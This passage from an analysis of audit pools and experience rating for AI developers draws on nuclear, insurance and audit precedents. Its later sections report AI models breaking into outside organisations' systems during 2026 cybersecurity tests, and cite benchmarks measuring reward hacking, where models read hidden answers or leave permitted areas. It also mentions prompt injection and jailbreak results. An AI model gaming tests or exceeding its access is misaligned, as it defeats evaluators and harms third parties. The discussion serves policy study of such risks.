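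The act also caps the industry's total liability, which critics call a subsidy. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 involved three reactors and caused over $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide on any further compensation. Operators can therefore shift part of their risk to the public as well as to each other.

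Sharing damages could make developers less careful, just as sharing audit costs can. Friedman's main safeguard is that the developer responsible would have to use up its own money before the others paid. He concedes that this could backfire if the bankrupt company was close to a safety breakthrough, or if a less careful competitor bought its assets. The law could instead require the others to start paying before the developer runs out of money, and treat their payments as a loan that the developer must repay.

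The threat of losing its own money does little to deter a developer that is already close to bankruptcy. Bohn and Hall's *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* argues that guaranty funds have this problem, especially with insurers that are insolvent or nearly so. A failing insurer can raise cash by selling more policies, and customers don't demand a lower price for the risk that it fails because the fund protects them. An AI start-up running out of money might take similar risks to win customers or investors before it fails.

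### Would rivals monitor each other?

Shared liability gives developers a reason to want their rivals monitored, but each would prefer that someone else paid. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that E causes a catastrophe and leaves $60 billion unpaid, of which A, B, C and D would owe 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A yearly inspection of E costs $15 million and would halve the chance, saving the four of them an expected $30 million a year. But A would save only $12 million of this, and B, C and D would save $9 million, $6 million and $3 million, so none of them would pay for the inspection alone.

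They would also need access to E's models, which E is unlikely to give its competitors. A pool with independent auditors deals with both problems, so shared liability seems more useful as a reason to join a pool than as a replacement for one.

The history of nuclear power somewhat supports this view. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that operators founded no mutual or effective body to police themselves until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The retrospective premiums had existed for only four years by then, so the delay is weak evidence that they would never have worked. Trout works for an AI insurer and favours mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks.

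After the accident, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The mutual insures only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to help set premiums. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, which can be harsh. In one case that Trout cites, the institute got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

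A shared bill can hardly have caused this change, because no operator received one. Private insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and the claims never reached the second layer of insurance. In Trout's account, the operators realised that another accident anywhere could ruin the whole industry.

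The premiums may still have made owners more careful with their own reactors. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, concluded that larger retrospective premiums increase an owner's incentive to install safety systems. This effect is useful, but it doesn't require owners to monitor their competitors.

The best evidence for monitoring comes from life insurance. Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan (1996), in *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem*, found that life insurers' portfolios had lower overall stock market risk in states where insurers rather than taxpayers pay for failed insurers, as one would expect if insurers monitor each other more closely when they have to pay. However, these insurers also held more risky assets, balanced by more capital, so sharing the cost of failures didn't simply make them cautious.

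Home insurers seem to try to avoid paying a failed competitor's claims. *Insurance Guaranty Funds* (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) compared how the same healthy insurers behaved in states where a failing competitor operated and in states where it didn't. The insurers sold less insurance in the states where they might have to cover its claims, and were more likely to leave those states. The drop in premiums was more than twice as large in states that gave no tax relief for the payments. In New York, where insurers' payments are set in advance and don't depend on failures, there was no significant drop.

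AI developers couldn't escape a national scheme by leaving one state, but they could reduce whatever the formula uses to set their share, for example by renting a model from a company outside the scheme instead of training their own. The New York result suggests charging developers a regular premium before anything goes wrong, so that they can't cut their share when a rival gets into trouble.

Trout's preferred design does this through a mandatory insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally a mutual. Its premiums wouldn't come close to covering the worst cases. If five developers each paid $100 million a year, they would need 120 years to save $60 billion. But better inspections could lower their annual premiums, and a mutual would give them a jointly owned body to carry out those inspections.

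## Protecting clean members from another member's failure

Even a developer that refuses to share a rival's damages can't easily avoid sharing its bad reputation. After a serious incident at E, customers may not know how A differs from E and so may think worse of every member. They may also decide that the auditor who passed E is lax, and doubt every other developer it passed. A government may respond with rules for the whole industry, whatever customers think.

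A pool has to know which of these is happening before choosing a remedy. Publishing more about A helps if customers confuse it with E, but much less if they no longer trust the auditor who supplies the information. A rule for all developers will apply to A whether or not A belongs to the pool.

### When customers can't tell members apart

Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) was a first attempt to model group reputation formally. In the model, a group's reputation comes from its members' past behaviour. Outsiders rely on it because they see each member's own record imperfectly, and they would ignore it if they saw every record perfectly. They must still see something of each record, or no member would gain by behaving well.

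Suppose 20% of a group's members cut corners, and outsiders catch half of them. A member with no known faults then has an 11% chance of having cut corners. If 60% of the members cut corners, the chance is 43%, so the same clean record gives much less assurance. If outsiders caught 90% of the corner-cutters in this second group, the chance would fall to 13%.

A bad group reputation can also sustain itself. In Tirole's model, some people are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat when it pays. If a group is honest, buyers trust anyone in it with no known faults, so the opportunists protect their records. If it is corrupt, buyers distrust even people with no known faults, so honesty earns little and the opportunists cheat. A single bad period can have permanent effects. Those who cheated have less reputation to protect, and buyers can't tell newcomers from them, so newcomers face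 the same suspicion and start cheating too. A short crackdown doesn't reverse this in the model, although Tirole calls that an example, not a general result.

A careful developer that joins an audit pool after a scandal might therefore get little credit for its own record. The pool can address this because its auditors see confidential material that customers never will, so it can expel a member for faults that customers couldn't have found. Tirole compares this kind of group to a car manufacturer. Buyers don't know who built their car, but the manufacturer does and can fire a bad worker.

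The model fits frontier AI imperfectly because the developers are few and well known. Customers can easily tell OpenAI from Meta, though they can't easily compare how well each company controls its models.

Being well known didn't protect Germany's carmakers, though. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimate that the scandal cut the value consumers placed on other German manufacturers' vehicles by an average of $2,057, and those manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6%. These companies shared no auditor or safety mark with Volkswagen, so a shared nationality was apparently enough to hurt them. The estimates depend on separating the scandal's effect on reputation from anything else that hurt German carmakers at the time, such as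 a general turn against diesel.

### When the auditor loses credibility

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, can be used to work out how far a failure should damage trust in a shared auditor. Suppose outsiders think there is a 90% chance that the auditor is rigorous and a 10% chance that it's lax. A member certified by a rigorous auditor has a 5% chance of a serious incident in a year. With a lax auditor, the chance is 30%. Before anything happens, the expected risk at each member is

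0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

Then E has an incident. The chance that the auditor is lax rises to

(0.1 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.075 = 0.4, or 40%.

The expected risk at each of the other members is now 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 15%. A's expected risk has doubled, although nothing at A has changed.

| What outsiders have seen | Chance that the auditor is lax | Expected risk at another member |
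|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 7.5% |
| An incident at E | 40% | 15% |
| An incident at E and a year without one at the other four | 16% | 9.1% |
| Incidents at both D and E | 80% | 25% |

A year without serious incidents at the other members repairs much of the damage, because a lax auditor would probably have missed something at one of them too. But this only works if outsiders hear about every serious incident, since a clean record is much weaker evidence when members can hide them.

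The damage also depends on how much difference people think audits make. If a lax auditor raised a member's risk only from 5% to 10%, E's incident would raise the expected risk at A from 5.5% to just 5.9%. So a failed audit does the most damage to a pool that advertises its audits as the reason its members are safe.

The best-known real case is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. In January 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had shredded Enron documents. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) studied what happened to the share prices of Andersen's other clients. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002), the 284 clients in the sample lost about 2% of their market value in the three days after the admission, and clients of the Houston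 office, which had audited Enron, lost about 4%. The average loss was $37.1 million per client, or more than $10 billion in total.

Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, found that two facts account for the larger losses among Andersen's clients, including those in Houston: oil prices fell sharply over the same days, and Andersen's clients were in different industries from those of the other large auditors. The losses do fit the calculation's prediction that the clients closest to the failed audit lose most, but two other Enron-related events also gave little sign of an effect on reputation.

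In *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment on Its Client Firms*, Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou found that the market also reacted negatively to Andersen's clients later, when prosecutors indicted the firm on March 14, 2002. But by then investors could also expect the clients to have the trouble and expense of finding a new auditor, regardless of how good the old audits were.

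The case of ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's largest audit firms, is more convincing. The firm had audited Kanebo, a cosmetics company that overstated its income by about $1.9 billion. Auditors from the firm admitted taking part in the fraud, and in May 2006 the regulator announced a two-month suspension. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, found that about a quarter of the firm's clients left. Investors could rarely sue auditors in Japan, so concern about whether the auditor could pay damages doesn't explain the departures. The clients that left in those months didn't follow their old audit partners to new firms either.

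Rival auditors gained clients after the Kanebo fraud, whereas Volkswagen's German rivals lost customers after its emissions scandal. This may be because the Kanebo fraud gave clients a reason to doubt one audit firm, and they could see the others as alternatives. A common safety mark makes developers look more alike, so when one fails, the others could lose customers rather than gain them.

The share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients fell only slightly, though Skinner and Srinivasan warn that the news came out too gradually to measure the effect well. Clients may also have lost little because they could switch auditors, which a member that has to use the pool's auditor can't do.

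### When the whole industry gets the blame

Governments sometimes penalise a whole industry because they can't work out which firm was responsible. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives the example of American toxic waste dumps. The government couldn't tell which companies had contributed to them, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the cleanup. Similarly, after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, one broker complained that insurers had become reluctant to cover any operation associated with chemicals, even one that posed no danger to the public.

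Barnett and King measured this kind of harm by following the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000. They selected 92 accidents that killed or injured someone, excluding Bhopal as too extreme. For each accident, they compared the other firms' share prices over the next five days with the prices expected from the movement of the whole market.

Before Bhopal, an accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same industry by about 0.3% on average. Between Bhopal and the start of the industry's Responsible Care programme, the loss was about 1.1%, roughly what the firms responsible for the accidents lost on average over the whole study. After the programme began, the loss to other firms was negligible. The 0.3% figure is the least reliable, since only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal.

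Barnett and King tested whether the improvement after Responsible Care began could be explained by people forgetting Bhopal, and found no significant effect of the time since the disaster. They also found that the improvement came from accidents at member firms, which did less harm to other firms once the programme existed. Members were no better protected than non-members from other firms' accidents.

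This makes it harder for a pool to sell protection as a benefit of membership, because a developer that never joined would get the same protection free. Barnett and King think that the programme's members reassured the public through plant tours, advertising and quick communication after accidents, but they didn't measure any of this. If they are right, a programme can reduce spillover without making anyone safer, so calm customers wouldn't be proof that a pool's audits work.

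### Three AI companies and one evaluator

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI was the first, disclosing the Hugging Face incident in July. Anthropic then checked more than 141,000 of its test runs and reported on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. Two of the three hadn't noticed, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta disclosed its case on August 5.

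Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all used the same outside evaluator, an Israeli start-up called Irregular. Business Standard's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* reports that an error in the setup of Irregular's tests gave Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access that they shouldn't have had. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said that OpenAI also had a case during the same evaluation. The Hugging Face breach had a different cause. Irregular said that it had no open issues and would publish advice on running such tests securely.

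The companies had no pool and had each hired Irregular separately, but a failure at Irregular could still affect all of them. A developer that avoids pools can therefore still share an evaluator with its rivals, and without a pool nobody may notice how many developers depend on the same one. Customers could reasonably wonder how carefully Irregular did the rest of its work, though the setup error isn't evidence that it passed unsafe models.

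Officials directed their reaction partly at one company and partly at the industry. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face breach. In the same week as Meta's disclosure, the White House invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss a voluntary framework for cybersecurity testing. The framework was already final by then, so the meeting may not have been a response to the incidents.

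The White House accord in September is better evidence of an industry-wide response. Its signatories agreed to make sure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and Infosecurity Magazine links this wording to the summer's disclosures. The three signatories that hadn't reported incidents accepted the same commitments as the three that had. But the accord is voluntary, so it didn't place a heavy burden on the uninvolved companies.

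Less is known about customers. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Business Standard that the breaches might increase interest in open-weight models, which companies can run on their own systems. Developers of these models could then gain from their rivals' trouble, but this is a forecast, and neither report has figures for customers won or lost. The White House also told developers that its planned testing scheme wouldn't cover open-weight models, so some of them might gain customers for reasons unrelated to safety.

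### Testing the remedies

The most obvious remedy is to publish each member's results separately, so that customers can compare A with E. This works best if it is done before anything goes wrong. Suppose outsiders already knew from published results that E was risky, with a 25% chance of an incident under a rigorous auditor and 40% under a lax one. E's incident would then raise the chance that the auditor is lax from 10% to only 15%, and the expected risk at A to 8.8% instead of the 15% it would reach without published results. An auditor that warned everyone about E hasn't failed when E has an incident. Barnett and King similarly argue that people learn little from an accident if they already understand the risk.

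Separate results are less useful once the auditor loses credibility, because the same auditor produced all of them. Back-checks like those in Gujarat would help. If a second team had already repeated some of A's tests and got the same results, customers would have a reason to trust A that didn't depend on the first auditor.

The pool should also say publicly who was responsible for a failure, because the companies involved can't be relied on to agree. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, whereas Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and its evaluation partner. An independent investigator could determine whether the fault lay with the developer, the auditor or the pool's own test, and other members would then know whether they had reason to worry.

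Naming the cause of a failure can increase the damage to other members. If the fault was in a shared test environment, everyone who used it has to check for the same problem, and customers will notice. But this spillover is useful because it can reveal other incidents. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular, and Anthropic found its own because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. A pool should try to prevent unjustified suspicion without discouraging checks like these.

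When the pool suspends E's right to use its mark, customers learn that E is no longer typical of the members. But this does nothing about the auditor who certified E, so the expected risk at A stays at 15%. Suspending the auditor is a much stronger step and may make things worse for its other clients. In Japan, the market learned from the suspension itself that ChuoAoyama's problems went beyond one audit. The regulator limited the disruption by starting the suspension on July 1, after the annual reporting season, and most clients came back afterwards. An AI pool has no such quiet season, but it could have a replacement ready before it suspends an evaluator.

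Using more than one auditor limits how far the doubt can spread. If A, B and E share an auditor while C and D use another, E's incident raises the expected risk at A and B to 15% and leaves C and D at 7.5%. This assumes outsiders judge the two auditors separately. The doubt will also spread to C and D if outsiders blame the pool for choosing a bad auditor, or if both auditors run the same faulty test.

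The disadvantage is that each auditor builds a track record more slowly. After E's incident, it takes about six years of incident-free work, added up across members, to bring the chance that the auditor is lax back to 10%. That would take a year and a half with four other members, but three years with only A and B. Good evaluators are scarce, so a pool of five could probably support at most two general auditors. Specialists in areas like biology might have to work for all the members.

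In 2006, PricewaterhouseCoopers set up a second, smaller firm in Japan called Aarata and presented it as better than its existing affiliate, ChuoAoyama. Sony, Toyota and about 50 other clients moved to Aarata. ChuoAoyama renamed itself Misuzu and kept most of the rest, until accounting irregularities at another client led to its closure. The split protected the clients that moved, but it also publicly marked ChuoAoyama as second best. Larger clients and those with more room to grow were the most likely to leave ChuoAoyama, so if an audit pool let members switch auditors after a failure, its weakest members might be left together with the discredited member.

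A prompt review of the failed audit is probably the most useful remedy, because it directly addresses whether the auditor was lax. Suppose a review clears a rigorous auditor 90% of the time and a lax one 20% of the time. If it clears E's auditor, the chance that the auditor was lax falls from 40% to 13%, and the expected risk at A falls to 8.2%. If it finds the audit lax, the expected risk at A rises to 26%.

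A review could bring good or bad news, and the expected risk at A, averaged over both results, is still 15%. Members benefit by getting an answer within weeks instead of years, and a chance to get a new audit if they need one. The reviewer has to be willing to find fault, because if it clears every auditor, outsiders learn nothing and the expected risk at A stays at 15%. For that reason, neither the auditor nor the member that failed should choose the reviewer.

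The review should also cover the auditor's work for other members. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A pool that kept a list of these assumptions could quickly see which findings about A relied on the same test, team or environment as the failed audit of E, then withdraw those and leave the rest in force.

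### Helping a weak member improve

These remedies do little if a government responds to the whole industry. The surest protection then is to prevent E's incident, which gives the other members a reason to help E. After Three Mile Island, the founding chairman of the nuclear industry's inspection institute said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." In the chemical industry, the trade press reported that large members of Responsible Care were helping small ones, according to Barnett and King.

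Suppose an incident at E would cost each of the other four members $25 million in lost contracts, and better safeguards would cut E's yearly chance of an incident from 20% to 10%. The safeguards would save each of the four an expected $2.5 million a year, or $10 million together. That is twice the $5 million subsidy needed to keep E in the pool in the earlier example. Expelling E would save the subsidy, but outsiders might still associate E with the other developers, and the pool's auditors could no longer make E fix anything.

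Help for E should pay for specific remedial work, such as an engineer to fix the monitoring system or an extra round of tests, because a general discount would leave E free to spend the money on something else. The pool's own staff should provide the help where possible, so that competitors don't get access to E's models.

Not every member will want to help pay for another member's repairs. If A expects an incident at E to lose it $25 million through general suspicion but gain it $40 million in business from E's customers, A would be better off letting E fail. The members should therefore agree on a repair budget when they set up the pool, before any of them knows which one will need it.

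## Rating safety records without punishing disclosure

A common repair budget spreads the cost of a weak member's faults over the whole pool. Basing fees partly on past safety records (experience rating) puts some of that cost back on the weak member. This encourages developers to have fewer faults, but also to report fewer of the faults they have. A badly designed rating could therefore improve members' records while making the members less safe.

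### What could count in a record

Becoming safer should be the easiest way for a developer to improve its safety record. None of the obvious measures fully meets this standard.

| Evidence | Noise | Cheapest way to game it | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | High, because serious ones are rare | Don't look, or don't report | Discovery, reporting and part of the risk |
| Audit findings | Moderate, since deeper audits find more | Narrow the scope or withhold records | What the auditors see |
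| Repair times | Low if there are many faults | Close a fault with a superficial fix | Nearly everything |
| Test scores | Depends on the setup and number of runs | Train on similar tests | The model and its instructions |
| Access given | Low | Hand over a lot of useless material | Everything |

Incident counts measure what everyone wants to prevent, but over a short period they can fail to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 30% chance. After two years, 90% of careful developers have a clean record, and so do 49% of careless ones. The count also depends on whether developers look for incidents. Anthropic found its 2026 break-ins by searching old test runs, and a developer that never searched would have had a better record.

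Repair times are a more promising basis for ratings. An audit might turn up dozens of faults, so luck matters less, and a developer that wants a better score mostly has to fix them. Auditors would need to retest each repair with a new version of the problem, because a developer could otherwise patch only the exact case they found.

Access is easy to measure, but it shows how open a developer is, not how safe, so it is more useful for deciding how far to trust the other evidence. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release. A pool could give a clean result less weight if the auditors had only a few days, but still give full weight to any fault they found.

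A pool could also rate members on their written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety plans on 65 weighted criteria and gives a supporting quote and reasoning for every score. This makes the scores easy to check, but a company can improve a document without changing anything else. Insurers have had more success with practices they can verify. Anaesthetists who adopted certain safety practices got 15 to 25% off their malpractice premiums, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). A pool could similarly give a discount to members that keep complete logs of what their AI agents do.

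### The Gray Swan tracker

In early December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

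A pool might be tempted to base its fees directly on these numbers. An outside company ran the same tests on every developer, so a developer can't improve its score by withholding information. Even the small rates matter, because agents get many chances to cheat each day, as Gray Swan argues in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent would cheat about eight times in 1,000 chances.

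Other tests partly support the ranking. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of task, from protein design to chess, most with a planted opportunity to cheat. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash again did badly, with overall scores of 78% and 75%. But although two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, are level on Gray Swan's test, Opus 5.5 scored 11% on *CheatBench* while Fable 5.1, the version before 5.2, scored 46%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven older models on machine-learning tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worst, at 76.1%. It is reasonable to conclude from these tests that some models cheat far more than others, but not that a model at 8% deserves twice the surcharge of one at 4%.

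The tests also define cheating differently. In one *CheatBench* task, a model has to work out where someone took a photograph, and it cheats if it tries to open a file containing the answer. *BAITBENCH* looks at the model's final solution. In one of its tasks, agents often read the hidden answers, but under the judges' instructions this was reward hacking only if the solution used them. The same behaviour could therefore raise a developer's fee under one test and leave it unchanged under another.

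Small samples are a further problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one model's results on Gray Swan's reward hacking benchmark by scenario, and many of them rest on only five runs. A model that cheated 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing five runs without cheating. The choice of scenarios also affects the score. Beam never left the permitted area in a hacking exercise that it could solve honestly, but did so in four of five runs when there was no other way to finish. Adding more impossible tasks would presumably have raised its reward hacking score even if the model had not changed.

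Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it rates. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among its customers, and Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for reward hacking. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because Google and xAI are customers too, and Nvidia's models did poorly although Nvidia helped develop 12 of the benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. A pool that used the scores to set fees would still need a second tester because of these ties.

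A low cheating rate is weak evidence about other dangers. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and 4 Carbon, did best in the tracker on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Google did much worse in July on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 249 jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro that each worked on most harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. No test of finished models can show how quickly a company fixes faults or what it runs internally.

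### Developer, model or deployment

Google's rating would depend heavily on how the pool combined its two models' cheating rates. Their simple average is 35.4%. An average weighted by use would be 13.5% if 90% of Google's customers used Gemini 4 Neon and the rest used Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 57.3% if the proportions were reversed. A developer could also game a simple average by releasing several harmless models that hardly anyone uses.

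Rating each model separately avoids the averaging but misses what the models have in common, such as the company's security and how it responds to incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses companies instead. Weil likewise wants insurance policies to cover developers rather than particular models, as ordinary business insurance covers a firm's operations as a whole.

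A deployment is a model together with the software around it, and that software can matter as much as the choice of model. Phan and colleagues ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in Meta's own agent software and in a general-purpose alternative. Its average cheating rate was 41.6% in Meta's software and 96.6% in the alternative. Meta could fairly object to a fee based on results from software it didn't write, but customers who build their own agents may see a cheating rate closer to the higher figure.

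The best compromise is probably to charge the developer but keep a separate record for each model and deployment. The pool would test each important model in the developer's own software and in one common setup, then weight the results by use. Models the developer uses only internally would need their own weight, since they may have few users but a lot of access. Auditors should check the usage figures because the developer supplies them.

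They should also check that customers get the same setup that was tested. Phan and colleagues found that adding a line such as "Don't cheat!" to the prompt could substantially reduce cheating, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to do its own work. A developer could easily add such a line for the test and remove it afterwards.

### How much weight a record deserves

A member with one bad year may be careless or unlucky. Insurers deal with this by charging partly on the member's own record and partly on the group's average:

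fee = Z × own average cost + (1 − Z) × pool average

Z is the credibility of the record, between 0 and 1. The standard formula is Z = n/(n + k), where n is the number of years on record. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* defines k as the average variance of one member's results from year to year, divided by the variance between the members' true long-run averages. A larger k lowers Z, so the record counts for less when a member's costs vary a lot from year to year and for more when members' long-run averages differ a lot.

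In the invented pool, the five developers' individual costs of $2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 million average $8 million. Suppose these are averages over two years and k is 6. Then Z = 2/(2 + 6) = 0.25, so a quarter of the spread between the members' records comes from lasting differences and the rest from luck. E pays 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 8 = $11 million for its individual costs, and A pays 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8 = $6.5 million. B, C and D pay $6.75, 7.25 and 8.5 million, so the fees still add up to $40 million.

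The table shows what A and E would pay, in millions of dollars, if their average costs stayed the same as their records grew.

| Years of record | Z | A pays | E pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 11 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 14 |
| 18 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 17 |

A short record therefore leaves much of the cross-subsidy in place. Each member also pays $4 million toward the shared costs, which brings E's total after two years to $15 million. E adds $20 million to the bill, so the others still cover $5 million, compared with $8 million under equal fees.

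This wouldn't save the fragile version of the pool, where shared costs are only $2 million. A would pay $6.9 million inside the pool and $4 million outside, so it would leave. Z would have to reach about 0.73 for A to stay, which takes more than 16 years when k is 6.

The pool could do better by applying the formula only to incident follow-up. Ordinary testing costs don't depend on luck, so each member can pay its own. Suppose, as before, that $12 million of E's cost is incident follow-up, and that the other four members have none. The average follow-up cost is then $2.4 million. With Z still at 0.25, E pays $8 million for its testing and $4.8 million for follow-up, or $12.8 million in total, while A pays $3.8 million instead of $6.5 million. In the fragile pool, A would no longer gain by leaving after three years. Incident costs are noisier than testing costs, though, so the right k would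 probably be higher than 6.

Nobody has the data to calculate k for AI audits, and five members would be too few to estimate it well. Open Actuarial Textbooks notes that insurers sometimes choose k by judgment, weighing how quickly the fee responds against how stable it stays. A will argue for a small k and E for a large one, so the founding agreement should set k and a date to review it.

### Old records and new models

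The formula assumes that a member's risk stays the same from year to year. Mahler shows in *Credibility with Shifting Risk Parameters, Risk Heterogeneity, and Parameter Uncertainty* that the formula fails when risk shifts over time. A driver's risk may change with a new route to work, and a frontier developer may replace its main model several times in the period an insurer would treat as one record.

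Under his equations, if k is still 6 but the correlation between a member's underlying risk in different years halves with each year between them, the total weight on E's two-year record falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and E pays $9.2 million instead of $11 million. A longer record hardly helps, because the total weight never rises above about 0.12. If AI developers change this fast, experience rating based on past costs will always be weak, and recent tests deserve more attention than old incidents.

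More tests in the same year don't fully solve this either. Mahler describes fluctuations that hit every insured party at once, such as a harsh winter for drivers. In his dice example, a single coin flip shifts the results of all the dice, and the credibility stays below 67% however many dice there are. A faulty benchmark or a newly discovered jailbreak could affect a pool's members in the same way, and running the faulty benchmark 10,000 times would not remove the error.

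A developer's safety record doesn't change predictably with new models. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than several newer models, partly because the older two found fewer of the planted clues. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also found that cheating generally rose over successive releases but fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A fee based on the earlier trend would have overcharged the developers of those two models.

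The pool therefore needs rules for when to rate a member again. Weil proposes that insurers reassess a developer when it starts a new frontier training run, decides to release a model's weights, or finds that a model has abilities beyond those already evaluated. Ordinary updates would stay under the existing policy. These triggers would suit a pool too, though someone has to define a "frontier" training run in advance.

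A developer shouldn't be able to escape a bad record by releasing a new model. Test scores should start again with each model, but repair times and access should carry over because they mostly reflect how the company works. The pool could charge a provisional fee at release and settle the difference at the end of the year. American workers' compensation insurers, which cover injuries at work, do this by basing the premium on estimated payroll and correcting it later. A provisional fee would also remove one reason to rush the tests before a release.

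### Why charging for incidents rewards silence

Workers' compensation is the best-known case of experience rating, and it shows the main danger. An American insurer compares an employer's past losses, typically over three years, with those expected of a similar employer. The resulting rating is 1 if losses were as expected. An employer rated 1.2 pays 20% more, and one rated 0.8 pays 20% less.

An employer can lower this figure by preventing injuries. It can also do so by paying doctors' bills itself, pressing injured workers not to file, or contesting their claims. In a 2002 study of firms in Quebec, Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon found that experience rating led firms to do more for safety and also to manage claims more aggressively. A fall in claims is therefore weak evidence of a fall in injuries. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have documented insurers encouraging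 policyholders to hide information.

Suppression could easily be worse in an AI pool. An injured worker has a financial reason to file a claim, but when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim may never notice, and the developer's staff gain nothing by reporting it.

The credibility formula weakens the incentive to hide incidents. Suppose E reports an incident that costs the pool $4 million to investigate. With Z at 0.25 and a two-year record, E's fee rises by $0.8 million a year for two years, so E pays $1.6 million and the other members pay the remaining $2.4 million. A higher Z removes more of the cross-subsidy but also increases what a member saves by not reporting, and no choice of k avoids this trade-off.

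### Credits, concealment charges and repair

A pool could charge members less for incidents they report themselves, add a charge for hiding incidents, or do both. If E hides the incident, it saves $1.6 million unless the auditors find out. The table shows the concealment charge, in millions of dollars, above which E does better by reporting. It assumes that E also pays the normal $1.6 million charge if auditors find the hidden incident.

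| Chance that auditors find it | No credit for self-reporting | Half off for self-reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0 |

Credits for disclosure and charges for concealment work much better together, and both cost less when the auditors are good. But a credit shouldn't exceed the charge for the incident, or a developer would profit from having incidents. The pool should also give credit only for useful reports that arrive before the auditors ask. Otherwise a developer could bury a serious incident among thousands of trivial ones.

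Concealment charges give developers a reason to avoid learning about incidents, because the pool has to show that the developer knew. The agreement should therefore require members to keep logs and search them regularly, and charge those that fail to search. Auditors can check whether a member searched its logs much more easily than they can check what a manager knew.

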